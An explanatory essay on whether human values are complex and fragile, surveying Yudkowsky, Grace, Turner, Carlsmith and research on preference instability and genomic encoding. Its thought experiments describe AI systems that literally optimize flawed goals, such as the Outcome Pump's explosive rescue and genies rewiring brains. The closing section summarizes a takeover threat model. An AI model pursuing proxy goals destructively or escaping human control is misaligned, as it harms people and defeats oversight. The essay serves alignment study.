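# Whether human values are complex and fragile, and what research on cognitive bias implies

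## The claims and the terms they use

Complexity of value and fragility of value are two claims from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Complexity of value is the claim that any adequate description of what humans value, written without further access to humans, must be long. Fragility of value is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth little by human standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for both in essays and papers between 2007 and 2011. Together they became the traditional reason to expect that a very capable AI system would be hard to make safe.

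A separate claim from psychology is that people's choices and ratings often change when nothing relevant to the options has changed. This is called preference instability. Some writers on alignment cite it as further evidence that human values are hard to specify. Others conclude from the same findings that people have no determinate values to specify, and therefore none that a machine could get wrong.

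### Telling the claims apart

*Value is Complex and Fragile*, a popular chapter from 2012, illustrates complexity with an everyday example. A man in Oxford wanted to buy a bike that same day and asked a remote assistant in India to find one. The assistant sent a list of bikes for sale all over the world. The man said the bike had to be local, and the next list was long and mostly expensive. He asked for something cheap and got listings for children's bikes, then asked for one to fit an adult man and got listings for bikes in need of repair. He had wanted a cheap, working, adult-sized bike in Oxford from the start but had not thought to say so. The complexity claim extends this observation to everything people care about.

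Values are fragile if a small error in specifying them can lose most of what matters. The usual comparison is a telephone number, because a caller who gets one of ten digits wrong does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the friend they wanted. Instability means that a person's choices change with irrelevant details, as when a diner orders whichever of fish or lamb is listed first, even though appetite, price and cooking are the same.

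None of these claims entails another. A printed telephone directory is very long, yet a misprint in it affects only one subscriber's entry, so length alone does not make errors serious. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum LessWrong, suggested in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* that human values might be like this. Dai accepted that people have many wants that do not reduce to one another, but suggested that most might be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy. Only a few would keep growing with the resources available, and an AI system with just those few as its goal could deliver almost everything its makers wanted. The argument assumes that values add up. If two of them multiply instead, leaving out the easily satisfied one reduces their product to zero, which would make human values fragile after all.

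Values can also be fragile without being complex. A telephone number is only ten digits long, but a call with one wrong digit won't reach the intended person. Similarly, an agent that cared only about paperclips would have a goal that fits on one line, but a universe full of staples would be worthless to it.

Whether someone's choices are stable doesn't show whether their values are complex. Someone who wants only money can still choose differently when the same offers come in a different order, because they are tired or bad at arithmetic, and someone with thousands of separate wants could in principle rank outcomes the same way every time. Stability doesn't show whether values are fragile either. A diner may waver between fish and lamb because the two are almost equally good, in which case getting the wrong one does little harm. A diner who always picks the lamb may be allergic to fish,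 so a mistaken order could make them ill.

Published statements often combine the claims. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry last revised in 2016, lists fragility as one of several sub-propositions that jointly imply complexity. Others are that value consists of many independent facts and that no simple principle generates them. He illustrates fragility by supposing that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI system with 950 of them might produce 0% of the value, rather than the 95% one would naively expect. One can accept that value consists of many independent facts but reject the claim that missing 5% of the specification could eliminate all the value, as in Dai's scenario.

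### The vocabulary

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 alignment papers and found that most do not define "value" and use "preferences" as a stand-in. A value, in the sense these arguments need, is something a person cares about, such as friendship or the welfare of their children, and it bears on an open-ended range of choices. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Researchers can observe preferences, or at least the choices and ratings that express them, which partly explains why the field relies on the word. But unstable choices in an experiment are evidence about preferences. Drawing a conclusion about values from them requires a further inference, and much of the dispute over bias is about that inference.

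People want some things for their own sake and others for what they bring. Philosophers call the former final goals (older alignment texts write "terminal") and the latter instrumental goals. A capable system can work out instrumental goals for itself. If its goal is to get across town, for example, it can work out that it needs a bus ticket. It can't work out a missing final goal in this way, which is easy to overlook while the system is weak. Yudkowsky imagines a machine whose only final goal is human happiness. If it has little power, it may well give people a little more freedom, because that makes them happier. A machine with far more power would look for whatever raises happiness most, and he expects this to be a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere.

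A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It can describe an agent only if the agent's choices are consistent, which rules out an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, observe that people break the axioms of utility theory when their choices depend on how someone frames the options. The same chapter assumes that a future advanced AI system will have a utility function over states of the world. This creates a mismatch throughout the debate, because the machine in the classic argument has a consistent ranking of outcomes and the people whose values it is supposed to copy, at least on the surface, do not.

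Optimization means searching among possible outcomes for those that score highest on some goal. Muehlhauser and Helm use "optimization power" for the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. They prefer the term to "intelligence" because people associate intelligence with other good qualities. A system with great optimization power need not be modest, honest, or open to moral argument.

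A system may optimize a proxy goal, which stands in for what is really wanted but matches it only in part. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) gives an extreme example, an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that makes any outcome its user specifies more probable. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Distance was a reasonable proxy for rescue across the outcomes the user had in mind, but the device searched a much larger set.

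The claim that human values are complex uses a measure from computer science called description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million alternating ones and zeros have a very short description length because a program of a few words can print them. For a record of a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly not much shorter than the record itself. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* applies this measure to all the judgments a person would make about possible outcomes. Since the brain is finite, some finite message describes all these judgments, but Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect a short one.

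Yudkowsky's later definition applies to an AI system that must be complete as it stands, with no further chance to look at humans, a condition that readers often miss. A short instruction such as "find out what people would approve of and do that" is not a counterexample, because the system would collect the missing information from people afterwards. He therefore claims that there is no "simple and non-meta solution" to the problem of what an AI system should prefer.

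A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard of rationality. A choice can be called biased only relative to such a standard. For example, a homeowner of modest means might refuse an even chance of winning £110,000 or losing £100,000. Refusing is a mistake under the rule "maximize expected money", since it gives up £5,000 on average, but it is sensible under the rule "maximize expected utility", because the loss would hurt far more than the gain would help. Calling a choice biased therefore assumes something about what the person ought to want or how they ought to pursue it.

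Alignment writers also use the word "bias" in a quite different sense. Yudkowsky and Dai both refer to biases that lead people to underestimate how complex human values are. Such biases would explain why some people reject the complexity claim, but they don't support the claim itself.

### How the argument developed

People had this worry before the current terms existed. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a 1984 passage in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned against leaving powerful machines to work out how to fulfil our wishes. Minsky thought it too simple to suppose that people have well-defined wishes and merely struggle to express them. "Our goals themselves are ambiguous," he wrote. So something close to the modern worry about unstable preferences was there from the start of the discussion.

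Yudkowsky's version began with two essays from November 2007, *Thou Art Godshatter* and *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. *Thou Art Godshatter* observes that natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet left people with no built-in concern for spreading them and no instinctive revulsion at condoms. People instead have many separate drives, which he uses to explain why their values are complex. *Value is Fragile*, his January 2009 essay on the fragility claim, holds that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth, where "metamorals" covers the standards by which people revise their morals. The essay supports this with examples of minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one component, such as boredom. It also says that only some single omissions would destroy all value, a limit that later summaries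 tend to drop.

Yudkowsky's conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) proposes "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as the basis for a safe design. The early argument was thus aimed at people who hoped a short written goal would be enough, and it is a mistake to read it as a claim that nobody could convey human values to a machine by other means.

Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 chapter brought in cognitive science. They first used a thought experiment to ask what an immensely powerful machine would do if it followed each of several moral theories literally. They then turned to psychology and neuroscience for what they hoped would be stronger evidence than intuition. They cited experiments in which people gave confident reasons for choices they had not made, and brain research that finds more than one valuation process at work in a single decision. They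 concluded that human values, as the brain encodes them, are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify".

Their evidence supports some parts of that phrase better than others. People who cannot report their own motives correctly may still have simple ones, so the experiments on self-knowledge bear on how difficult values are to discover. The findings on multiple valuation processes come closer to showing that values are complex. Muehlhauser and Helm did not regard the inconsistency as hopeless. They recommended aiming at what people would want if they knew more and had reflected on their desires, and they hoped these values might prove simpler than the ones people have now.

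Some of Yudkowsky's readers, including Dai, had expressed doubts about fragility by then. *On the fragility of values*, another forum essay, argues that the weak point is the initial definition and that values are reasonably robust once someone has spelled them out in full. The researcher Katja Grace made the best-known challenge in 2019. She pointed out that in all the standard examples, a person writes out values by hand and forgets something major. Machine learning had by then produced very good models of human faces, which nobody could have described adequately in words, and she suspected that it would also capture human values much more closely than a handwritten description. She also asked why a small error should be permanent if people could keep correcting the system.

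Her doubts came after engineers had largely stopped writing out goals for AI systems and had begun to have the systems learn them from examples and human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI system on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. They usually use a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict the human ratings and then scores the system's outputs in place of the raters. According to Ahmed and colleagues, researchers are now replacing human annotators with synthetic data and language models that act as judges, which puts one more step between the system and the people whose values it is meant to serve.

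People disagree about whether this history counts against the original claims. Some critics point to language models that predict human moral judgments well and infer that the problem was easier than Yudkowsky had thought. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* rejecting that reading. He wrote that the essay is about how much information has to go into a machine's goals, and he denied ever having claimed that a superintelligent machine would have trouble understanding or predicting human values.

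### What depends on the answer

The claims bear on how close to right an AI system's goals must be before people can safely let it act on them. Alignment researchers commonly accept the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system of any capability could have almost any goal. The thesis alone doesn't settle whether good goals are hard to install. Yudkowsky points out that if the right goal could be described very briefly, a benevolent system might be only slightly harder to build than one that maximized the amount of diamond in the universe.

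Complexity rules out that short cut, and fragility determines how serious the problem is. If human values are complex but tolerate error, developers can use a learned approximation and expect its mistakes to do harm roughly in proportion to their size. If values are also fragile, a system that is 95% right may be no better than one that is entirely wrong, and developers need either near-perfect accuracy or a dependable way to correct the system after it has begun to act. Yudkowsky ties several policy questions to this issue, including whether malicious developers or well-intentioned mistakes are the greater worry, and whether anyone should try to build a machine that acts on its own judgment of what is good when a more limited one that carries out instructions might be enough.

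If people's ratings shift with the wording of a question, a reward model fitted to those ratings will learn the effect of the wording along with whatever the raters care about. Developers could treat that effect as noise around a true value and try to remove it, provided a true value exists. But if people form their preferences only when answering, it is unclear what "slightly wrong values" means, because there is nothing definite for the machine's goal to differ from.

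## How complex human values are

### What the claim covers

The complexity claim concerns an AI system that gets no further information about people once it is built. Yudkowsky counts the claim as true if developers have no reliable way to give such a system a short goal that would achieve "enough of the possible value". He doesn't say how much is enough, but he suggests that a short goal might fail to achieve even 20%. A one-page program that reliably achieved 20% would refute that bold version of the claim.

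The description must also be one that developers could use, and the shortest usable description may be much longer than the shortest one that exists. Yudkowsky considers a very simple machine with perhaps a hundred internal states that finds human values by rerunning evolution until a species much like humanity appears. The program for this machine would be short, so human values would have a short description in the strict mathematical sense. He rules it out because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

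The length of a description also depends on what its reader already knows. "Do what is right" takes only four words because an English speaker brought up among people can fill in the rest. In the theory of description length, changing the programming language changes the length of a description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. Computer scientists can usually ignore this amount, but it matters for values because a translator from moral English into machine code would have to contain everything the four words leave out.

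Complicated behaviour is weak evidence of complicated values. As Yudkowsky notes, the desire to survive is enough by itself to lead people to do innumerable different things. Chess players have played a vast number of different games, yet their aim, checkmate, can be described in one sentence. Complicated outcomes are also weak evidence of complicated values. An agent that wanted only to fill the universe with pleasure would need mines, power stations and spacecraft, so a simple goal could produce a complicated universe. Conversely, a family with a long list of requirements for a holiday may find that an empty beach meets all of them. Evidence for the complexity claim has to concern what people want for its own sake.

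### Why evolution would leave many desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection did not produce animals that care only about spreading their genes. Such an animal is possible in principle. It would eat because food helps it reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as they stopped helping.

His explanation starts from the limits of early brains. An animal could not foresee that fat eaten in autumn would keep it alive through the winter to breed in spring, but it could find fat tasty. Selection therefore favoured brains that treated certain events as rewards. These events were close enough to the animal's behaviour for it to learn from them, and over many generations they correlated with reproduction. Separate rewards accumulated for food, nests, sex, alliances, helping siblings and much else. When some of our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to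 get the things they already found rewarding, since adding a planner to the existing system took far less genetic change than rebuilding it around one goal. The rewards also persisted after their link to reproduction broke, as it has for chocolate and recorded music. So people want many things for their own sake, and nothing in this history would make those things reducible to one another.

Most of this is uncontroversial biology, and it gives good reason to doubt that people have one underlying goal, but it tells us much less about how many goals they have. Yudkowsky writes of "a thousand shards of desire" but names perhaps a dozen and offers no way to count them. A few dozen drives with short definitions would fit the same evolutionary explanation.

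### Simple principles taken literally

Another argument for complexity is that simple principles have a poor record. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, the imaginary device that turned a rescue into an explosion, works by resetting time. The user assigns each outcome a probability that time will restart if it occurs, and only a run without a restart becomes history. Suppose time restarts with probability 99% if a coin lands heads and 1% if tails. A run with heads is then kept one time in 100 and a run with tails 99 times in 100, so the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In the story, the user holds up a photograph to identify the mother to the device, then makes a restart less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building.

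The device in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has a regret button as a safeguard. Pressing it almost certainly triggers a restart. After the explosion, a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button, so no restart is triggered. The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck. *Value is Complex and Fragile* adds a more careful wish, that within ten minutes she be sitting comfortably beside the user, physically and mentally unharmed. Thirteen firemen rush into the building and one brings her out, but the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

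Each new clause covers a case that someone has already noticed. The user has views about many others, such as whether it would be acceptable to sacrifice the family dog for the rescue, or a convicted murderer, or every copy of a piece by Bach. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

How badly a wish goes wrong depends on how strongly the device's settings favour extreme outcomes. Suppose that without the device, firemen would have a one in ten chance of saving the mother, and an explosion would have a one in a million chance of throwing her out. If the device restarts time after 99% of rescues and never after an explosion, a rescue is still a thousand times more likely than an explosion. The explosion becomes more likely only if the settings favour it by more than 100,000 to 1. The story is good evidence that a short wish omits most of what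 the user cares about, but weaker evidence that a short wish is always dangerous, because a device that only slightly favoured extreme outcomes would usually bring about an ordinary rescue.

Muehlhauser and Helm apply the same test to moral theories, which philosophers at least intend to cover every case. They imagine a Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. The genie has immense power and takes every definition literally. It will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. If nobody has prepared one, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone gives it.

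Hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much pleasure as possible, needs a definition of pleasure. Neuroscientists have found "hedonic hotspots", brain regions whose activity makes a sensation pleasant. If the definition refers to these, the genie could restructure human brains to respond as strongly as possible to one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground. If it refers to any reward signal, including a digital one, the genie could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward set to its maximum. If the genie followed negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimize suffering, it would kill everyone painlessly.

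A goal of satisfying people's desires also has problems, because each person's desires are partly inconsistent and satisfying one person often means frustrating another. Muehlhauser and Helm expect the genie to find it easier to change people's desires than to satisfy them, perhaps by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly. They doubt that adding rules would help, since a rule against harming humans needs a definition of harm, which raises the same problems as a definition of pleasure.

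In each case they infer from people's horror at the result that people value something the theory leaves out. These failures support the complexity claim only if other short principles would fail too. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't show this even for existing theories. They leave more than a dozen untested, including contractarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off. The number of possible principles is also enormous. There are more than 10^240 strings of 100 bytes, and although nearly all are nonsense as programs, philosophers have examined only a handful of the rest.

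Yudkowsky responds with a counting argument. He writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of all 1,000-byte strings have a description of 990 bytes. The actual fraction is far smaller, less than one in a trillion trillion, because each byte saved divides the number of available descriptions by 256. However, the calculation applies to strings picked at random, and a string generated by a simple rule can have a very short description however long it is. The counting argument therefore has to be combined with the evolutionary one, which gives a reason to think that no simple rule generated human desires.

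Muehlhauser and Helm compare the search for a moral theory with the search for a definition of knowledge. Since 1963, when Edmund Gettier refuted the standard definition, philosophers have answered each new proposal with a new counterexample. This suggests that values are hard to define partly because everyday concepts in general are hard to define in a sentence or two. Someone writing a machine's goal would still face this difficulty, since the goal would have to use many such concepts.

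### Lists of goods

Some moral philosophers did not expect to find a single principle. In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross held that four things are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure in proportion to virtue. The American philosopher William Frankena later listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. His list has eighteen entries, several with more than one item, including life, health, friendship, self-expression, adventure and a good reputation.

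Yudkowsky uses Frankena's list to support the complexity claim. He assumes that the entries do not reduce to one another, as his example of happiness without freedom is meant to show, and that many of them have no short definition that would separate their valuable forms from their worthless ones. The second assumption matters more for how long a full description of human values would be. If "virtue" takes a volume to define, Ross's list of four, with every entry defined, could be longer than Frankena's list of eighteen.

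Yudkowsky imagines a developer explaining "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The developer explains that human relationships should be with real people, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. The earlier answers don't settle this, so the developer has to supply a new fact. A full description of worthwhile happiness is as long as all such facts combined.

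People may overlook how much they are leaving out because they recognize good things so easily. According to *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property*, the difference between high-value and low-value happiness feels as plain as the difference between red and blue. People experience goodness as a single quantity, but the boundary between the two kinds of happiness is far more irregular than the boundary between two colours.

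Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection made our ancestors good at finding fruit trees and noticing who was plotting against them, and this gave people enough of the core to work out how the planets move. He sees no similar core in ethics, so he would not expect a machine that handled several moral problems well to handle an unfamiliar one. This may be too pessimistic, since people have used general principles such as "treat like cases alike" to reach moral conclusions that their ancestors would have found absurd. But someone who applies that principle must already know which cases are alike, and this knowledge may account for most of the length of a full description of human values.

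### Whether one value could cover them all

Hedonists reply that everything on Frankena's list is valuable only for the pleasure it brings. In their view, people pursue friendship and knowledge because these have usually made them happy, and over time come to call them good in themselves. This could explain how the desires arose. But many people say they would refuse a life of simulated friendships even if it contained more pleasure, which is hard to explain if they want friendship only for the pleasure.

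A hedonist can answer that such refusals are unreliable. Someone who pictures a life of pure pleasure may imagine being bored in it, although the description excludes boredom, or may prefer the life they know. This weakens the argument from the Golem Genie, which relies on people's reactions to worlds unlike anything they have experienced. Their horror at those worlds is poor evidence that they want anything besides pleasure, though they may still want other things.

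Hedonism can also be a theory about what is good, whether or not people want it. On this view, people who value friendship for its own sake are making a mistake. The complexity claim could still be true, since it concerns what humans actually value, but it would matter less, because a future without friendship might lack nothing of real worth.

Even someone who values only pleasure would have to give a machine more than the word "pleasure". They would need to say whether two identical copies of a happy mind contain twice the pleasure of one, and whether a program that stores a larger number in its reward register feels more pleasure. They would also have to choose between total and average pleasure, and find a way to compare universes with infinitely many people. A different answer to any of these questions could lead to a very different future. Still, the answers might fit in a few pages,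 much less than a full account of friendship, justice and beauty would need.

Other reductions start from a different value. Yudkowsky cites, as a warning, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to explain all human value as progress in compressing sensory data. Another kind of monist accepts that many values exist but holds that one further value settles every conflict between them. James M. Okapal distinguishes this view from that of the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that different conflicts may call for different overarching values. Chang's overarching values include the conflicting values as parts. If the monist's single value does too, naming it does not make human values simpler to describe, since its definition must still list the parts and explain how to weigh them.

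### Complexity that nobody values

A brain contains a great deal of detail that its owner does not value. Some people with Tourette syndrome swear involuntarily. A full description of their behaviour would include this, but most of them would gladly lose the tendency. How easily a particular person becomes addicted to gambling is another such detail. Evolution has left human motivation full of accidents like these, so the evolutionary argument supports a conclusion about values only if people would keep a good part of the detail if they thought carefully about it.

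People might not keep all their apparent values after reflection. Yudkowsky thinks a good future must respect boredom, because without it people might replay one ideal experience forever. But a person might see boredom as a nuisance, wish to feel it less often, and find no reason on reflection to preserve it. People who already feel that morality ought to be simple may discard more of their desires than others would, so some people's considered values could be simple while other people's were not.

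Supporters of the complexity claim have conceded some of this. Yudkowsky says one could coherently hold that only a manageable subset of human values is morally relevant. He also accepts that no one can establish the complexity claim with certainty without a theory of what makes a value count. Muehlhauser and Helm, who hoped that reflection would simplify people's values, ask whether someone free to choose their own desires would still demand regular doses of ice cream.

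One reason to expect human values to remain complex is that some desires tend to be self-perpetuating. Someone who wants a varied life, or wants their family to be safe, will usually want to keep wanting it, and will judge any proposal to give up the desire by that same desire. Dogmatic beliefs are self-perpetuating in the same way, but that is no reason to keep them. Whether it is a reason to keep a desire depends on how similar desires are to beliefs, which philosophers dispute.

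Even if human values would fit on one page after enough reflection, a developer who didn't know what to write on that page would still have to give the machine all the relevant evidence, and there is a lot of it. The possibility of a short answer therefore makes little difference to a machine built today. It could make a large difference to research, because it affects whether researchers have reason to look for an answer they can eventually type in or to reject any plan that ends that way.

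### How long the description might be

Nobody has measured the description length of human values, but the size of the genome limits how long the inherited part can be. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. This space has to hold everything that genes contribute to what people want, along with the instructions for building the body, so the inherited part of human values must take up far less than 775 megabytes. But 775 megabytes of plain text would fill more than a thousand novels, so the inherited part could still be too long for anyone to write out by hand.

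The 775-megabyte limit does not apply to what people learn. If a brain grew using only the information in its genes, the adult's values would fall under the limit however intricate the brain became, because the genes would be a short program that produced those values. But real brains also take in information from the world for decades, and none of it has to fit in the genome.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that listing every connection in the human cortex might take at least 10^15 bits. That is 125 terabytes, more than 100,000 times the capacity of the genome. Genes therefore can't specify the connections one by one and must instead specify rules for making them. A single rule, such as "join each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can lay out a network of any size.

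The team tested how much ability such rules can encode. They trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, and trained a second network with about 2,000 parameters to generate the first one's connections. The generated network identified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. When the compression was increased to about a thousandfold, accuracy was still 79%. On colour photographs of objects such as cars and cats, a 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training. Recognizing images is very different from wanting things, and the researchers do not present their method as a realistic model of brain development. But the results show that a network with very many connections can have a short description, so the number of connections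 in a brain is a poor guide to the complexity of its owner's values.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) describes how inherited rules and learned content combine. Young rats have an innate tendency to form a mental map, in which particular brain cells respond to particular places, but each rat has to learn the map of its own surroundings. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth and learn during their lives which faces belong to people they know. Values may develop in a similar way, if people inherit a readiness to become attached to whoever looks after them and learn to love those particular people.

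Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in July 2022 that the inherited part of human values must be fairly simple. Genes can link a reward to signals from the senses, because the nerves that carry those signals are in predictable places, but not to a learned concept such as death, because the neurons that represent it differ from person to person. Turner inferred that genes cannot directly make people fear death whenever they think of it. He suggested that many values develop from relatively simple inherited circuitry as a person learns.

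*The heritability of human values* (2022) criticizes the wider theory that Turner developed with Quintin Pope, a computer scientist. It objects that Turner's reasoning would also rule out inherited spines and retinas, because genes can inspect neither a finished organ nor a finished concept. Pope replied that the argument is only about how fixed circuitry can connect with concepts that a brain has not yet learned. Genes might get around this obstacle, for example by supplying a crude template of a face and attaching a reward to whatever concept later responds to it.

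Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain influenced Turner and Pope, guessed in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* that the inherited reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, while everything an adult likes or wants might take millions or billions. His own likes include a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani, and he observed that people obviously do not have a separate gene for each thing they like.

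Byrnes's figures are guesses, but they show that the length of a description of human values depends heavily on what counts as a value. A description of inherited drives might be no longer than a book. One that included people's attachments to particular friends, places and customs would be at least a thousand times longer. Developers could try to give a machine only the drives and a rule for how experience turns them into attachments. The machine would then have to observe people to learn who loves whom or what counts as a promise, but the complexity claim is about a machine that can't do this. A system can also learn a long description from data, so nobody has to write it.

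### Why value surveys don't give a short description

Human values might seem simpler than this because survey answers about them fall into ten broad groups. Since the 1980s, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his collaborators have asked people in dozens of countries how important values such as equality and wealth are as guiding principles in their lives. The groups are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

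Schwartz arranges the groups in a circle. People who prioritize one group tend to prioritize its neighbours too and to give less priority to the groups opposite. Two dimensions summarize the circle. One runs from openness to change to conservation, a preference for order and tradition. The other runs from self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success and power, to self-transcendence, or concern for others.

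Two numbers can thus give a fair idea of how one person's priorities differ from another's, but they leave out what people have in common. Almost everyone wants to be able to breathe, for example, so a question about breathing would not distinguish people or add anything to either dimension. Similarly, a clothing shop can describe its customers quite well by height and waist size, but those two measurements don't contain enough information to build a human body.

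Schwartz's survey also relies on respondents' own understanding of the values they rate. Someone who rates equality as very important already has some idea of what equality is and when it matters, but the survey records only the rating. Two people can give identical ratings and still disagree about whether a fair inheritance tax is 10% or 60%. A full description of their values would have to include what each of them means by "fair".

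## How fragile human values are

The length of a full description of human values does not settle how much it would cost to leave part of it out. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that some omissions would cost almost everything. He doesn't give the whole argument, because he thinks the defence would draw on 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, but the essay contains enough to reconstruct it as four premises:

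1. Valuable things come into existence only because something that values them acts to create them.
2. Some goal will strongly steer the future.
3. That goal will lack part of human values, unless it inherits them in detail and by a reliable route.
4. The loss of certain single parts would ruin the whole.

Yudkowsky would welcome a future unlike the present, even a galactic civilization of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he expects a future cut off from human values to be dull, with matter arranged into paperclips or something equally pointless. Some people object that other minds would find worth in their own goals. He replies that wanting many kinds of mind to flourish is itself a human value, held by only some humans, and that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to act on it.

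### Whether value can arise by accident

The premise that valuable things arise only when something aims to produce them is false if taken literally. Natural selection has no values, yet it produced people, and through them friendship and music. Yudkowsky accepts this and calls the process a "morally miraculous stupidity".

His supporters can answer that this accident happened on a planet that nobody else was using. Turner explains in a review of the debate why this matters. Even a world that is merely tolerable by human standards takes resources, and most goals are easier to achieve if those resources go elsewhere. A powerful system with such a goal would therefore leave little room for happy accidents. This answer works only if something does steer the future strongly, so the argument depends on its other premises.

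### Three minds with one part missing

Yudkowsky uses three imaginary minds to support the claim about losing a single value. One lacks boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.

Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is peculiar because humans want novelty for its own sake. Boredom is useful because it prompts exploration, but exploration is useful only up to a point. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with different hidden odds should try each for a while and then stay with the one that pays best. Most optimizers would likewise spend nearly all their time repeating the best option found so far.

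Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but none of this has happened. Boredom would not prevent this, because the mind could constantly feel novelty while nothing new happened. The remaining mind values real achievements but not experience, so it makes genuine discoveries in a universe where nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this is possible.

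None of these minds would see a mistake to correct, because by its own standards it would have made none. The loss would also be permanent, because nothing left would want to restore the missing value.

How persuasive the cases are depends on whether the reader sees the futures they describe as ruined. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), reports that a fair number of people, including several of his friends, would accept the first two, a future of repeated bliss or one of wonderful experiences in a simulation.

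The cases also remove a component completely, so they don't show what happens when every component is present but slightly distorted. A mind with half the usual susceptibility to boredom, for example, would still move on to new things, only less often.

Yudkowsky does not count every loss as fatal. A future without humour, for instance, would be poorer but could still contain love and discovery. How reassuring this is depends on how many components of human values are critical and how many errors a developer makes. Suppose there are 100 components and 5 are critical. Deleting one at random has a 5% chance of ruining the future, while deleting 20 at random has a 68% chance.

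### What counts as a small difference

The fragility claim concerns values that are "slightly" wrong, so it depends on what "slightly" means. Carlsmith proposed a general definition of fragility in 2024. Suppose two agents differ slightly in their values on reflection, the values they would endorse after careful thought. Value is fragile if a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values would by default be quite low in value according to the other. The definition applies to any two agents, human or not, and if the first agent's values differ only slightly from the second's, the reverse is presumably true as well.

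The definition leaves open whether people who start with slightly different attitudes would still differ after reflection. Carlsmith also gives a version that drops reflection and compares two systems of value directly. This version applies to an AI system that pursues paperclips even if it would have chosen staples after more thought.

Turner argues that fragility is a measure of sensitivity, so anyone who claims that values are fragile has to say what changes, by how much, and what the system then does. In the same way, a bridge's sensitivity to wind depends on the wind's strength and direction and on how the bridge is anchored. A faulty goal may be disastrous in a machine that relentlessly maximizes it but do little harm in one that settles for good enough. In Turner's view, much of the dispute that followed Grace's challenge came from people who had different machines in mind. Those who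 imagined a sudden takeover by a maximizer called values fragile, while those who imagined a gradual change with many partial safeguards called them robust.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the size of the error is the harder part to define. Two goals that seem similar to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation of the world, and the reverse can also happen. He suggests finding the measures of distance under which values are fragile, then working out which measure fits a given scenario. For example, if companies run by AI systems compete for profit, outcomes may count as close when they are equally profitable, even if one is much worse for people. No one has yet established the right measure for an AI system, so "95% correct" has no settled meaning.

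### How far off the goal would be

Grace doubts that the early examples fairly test even written goals. A writer may spend an hour imagining how a careless person would fail, but a hundred people working on a description for a hundred years might come quite close.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares now begin their argument with how AI systems are trained. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that modern machine learning gives people no way to specify a superintelligent system's goals, and that those goals are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values. In their view, the system would not care about people but would want the resources people need. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

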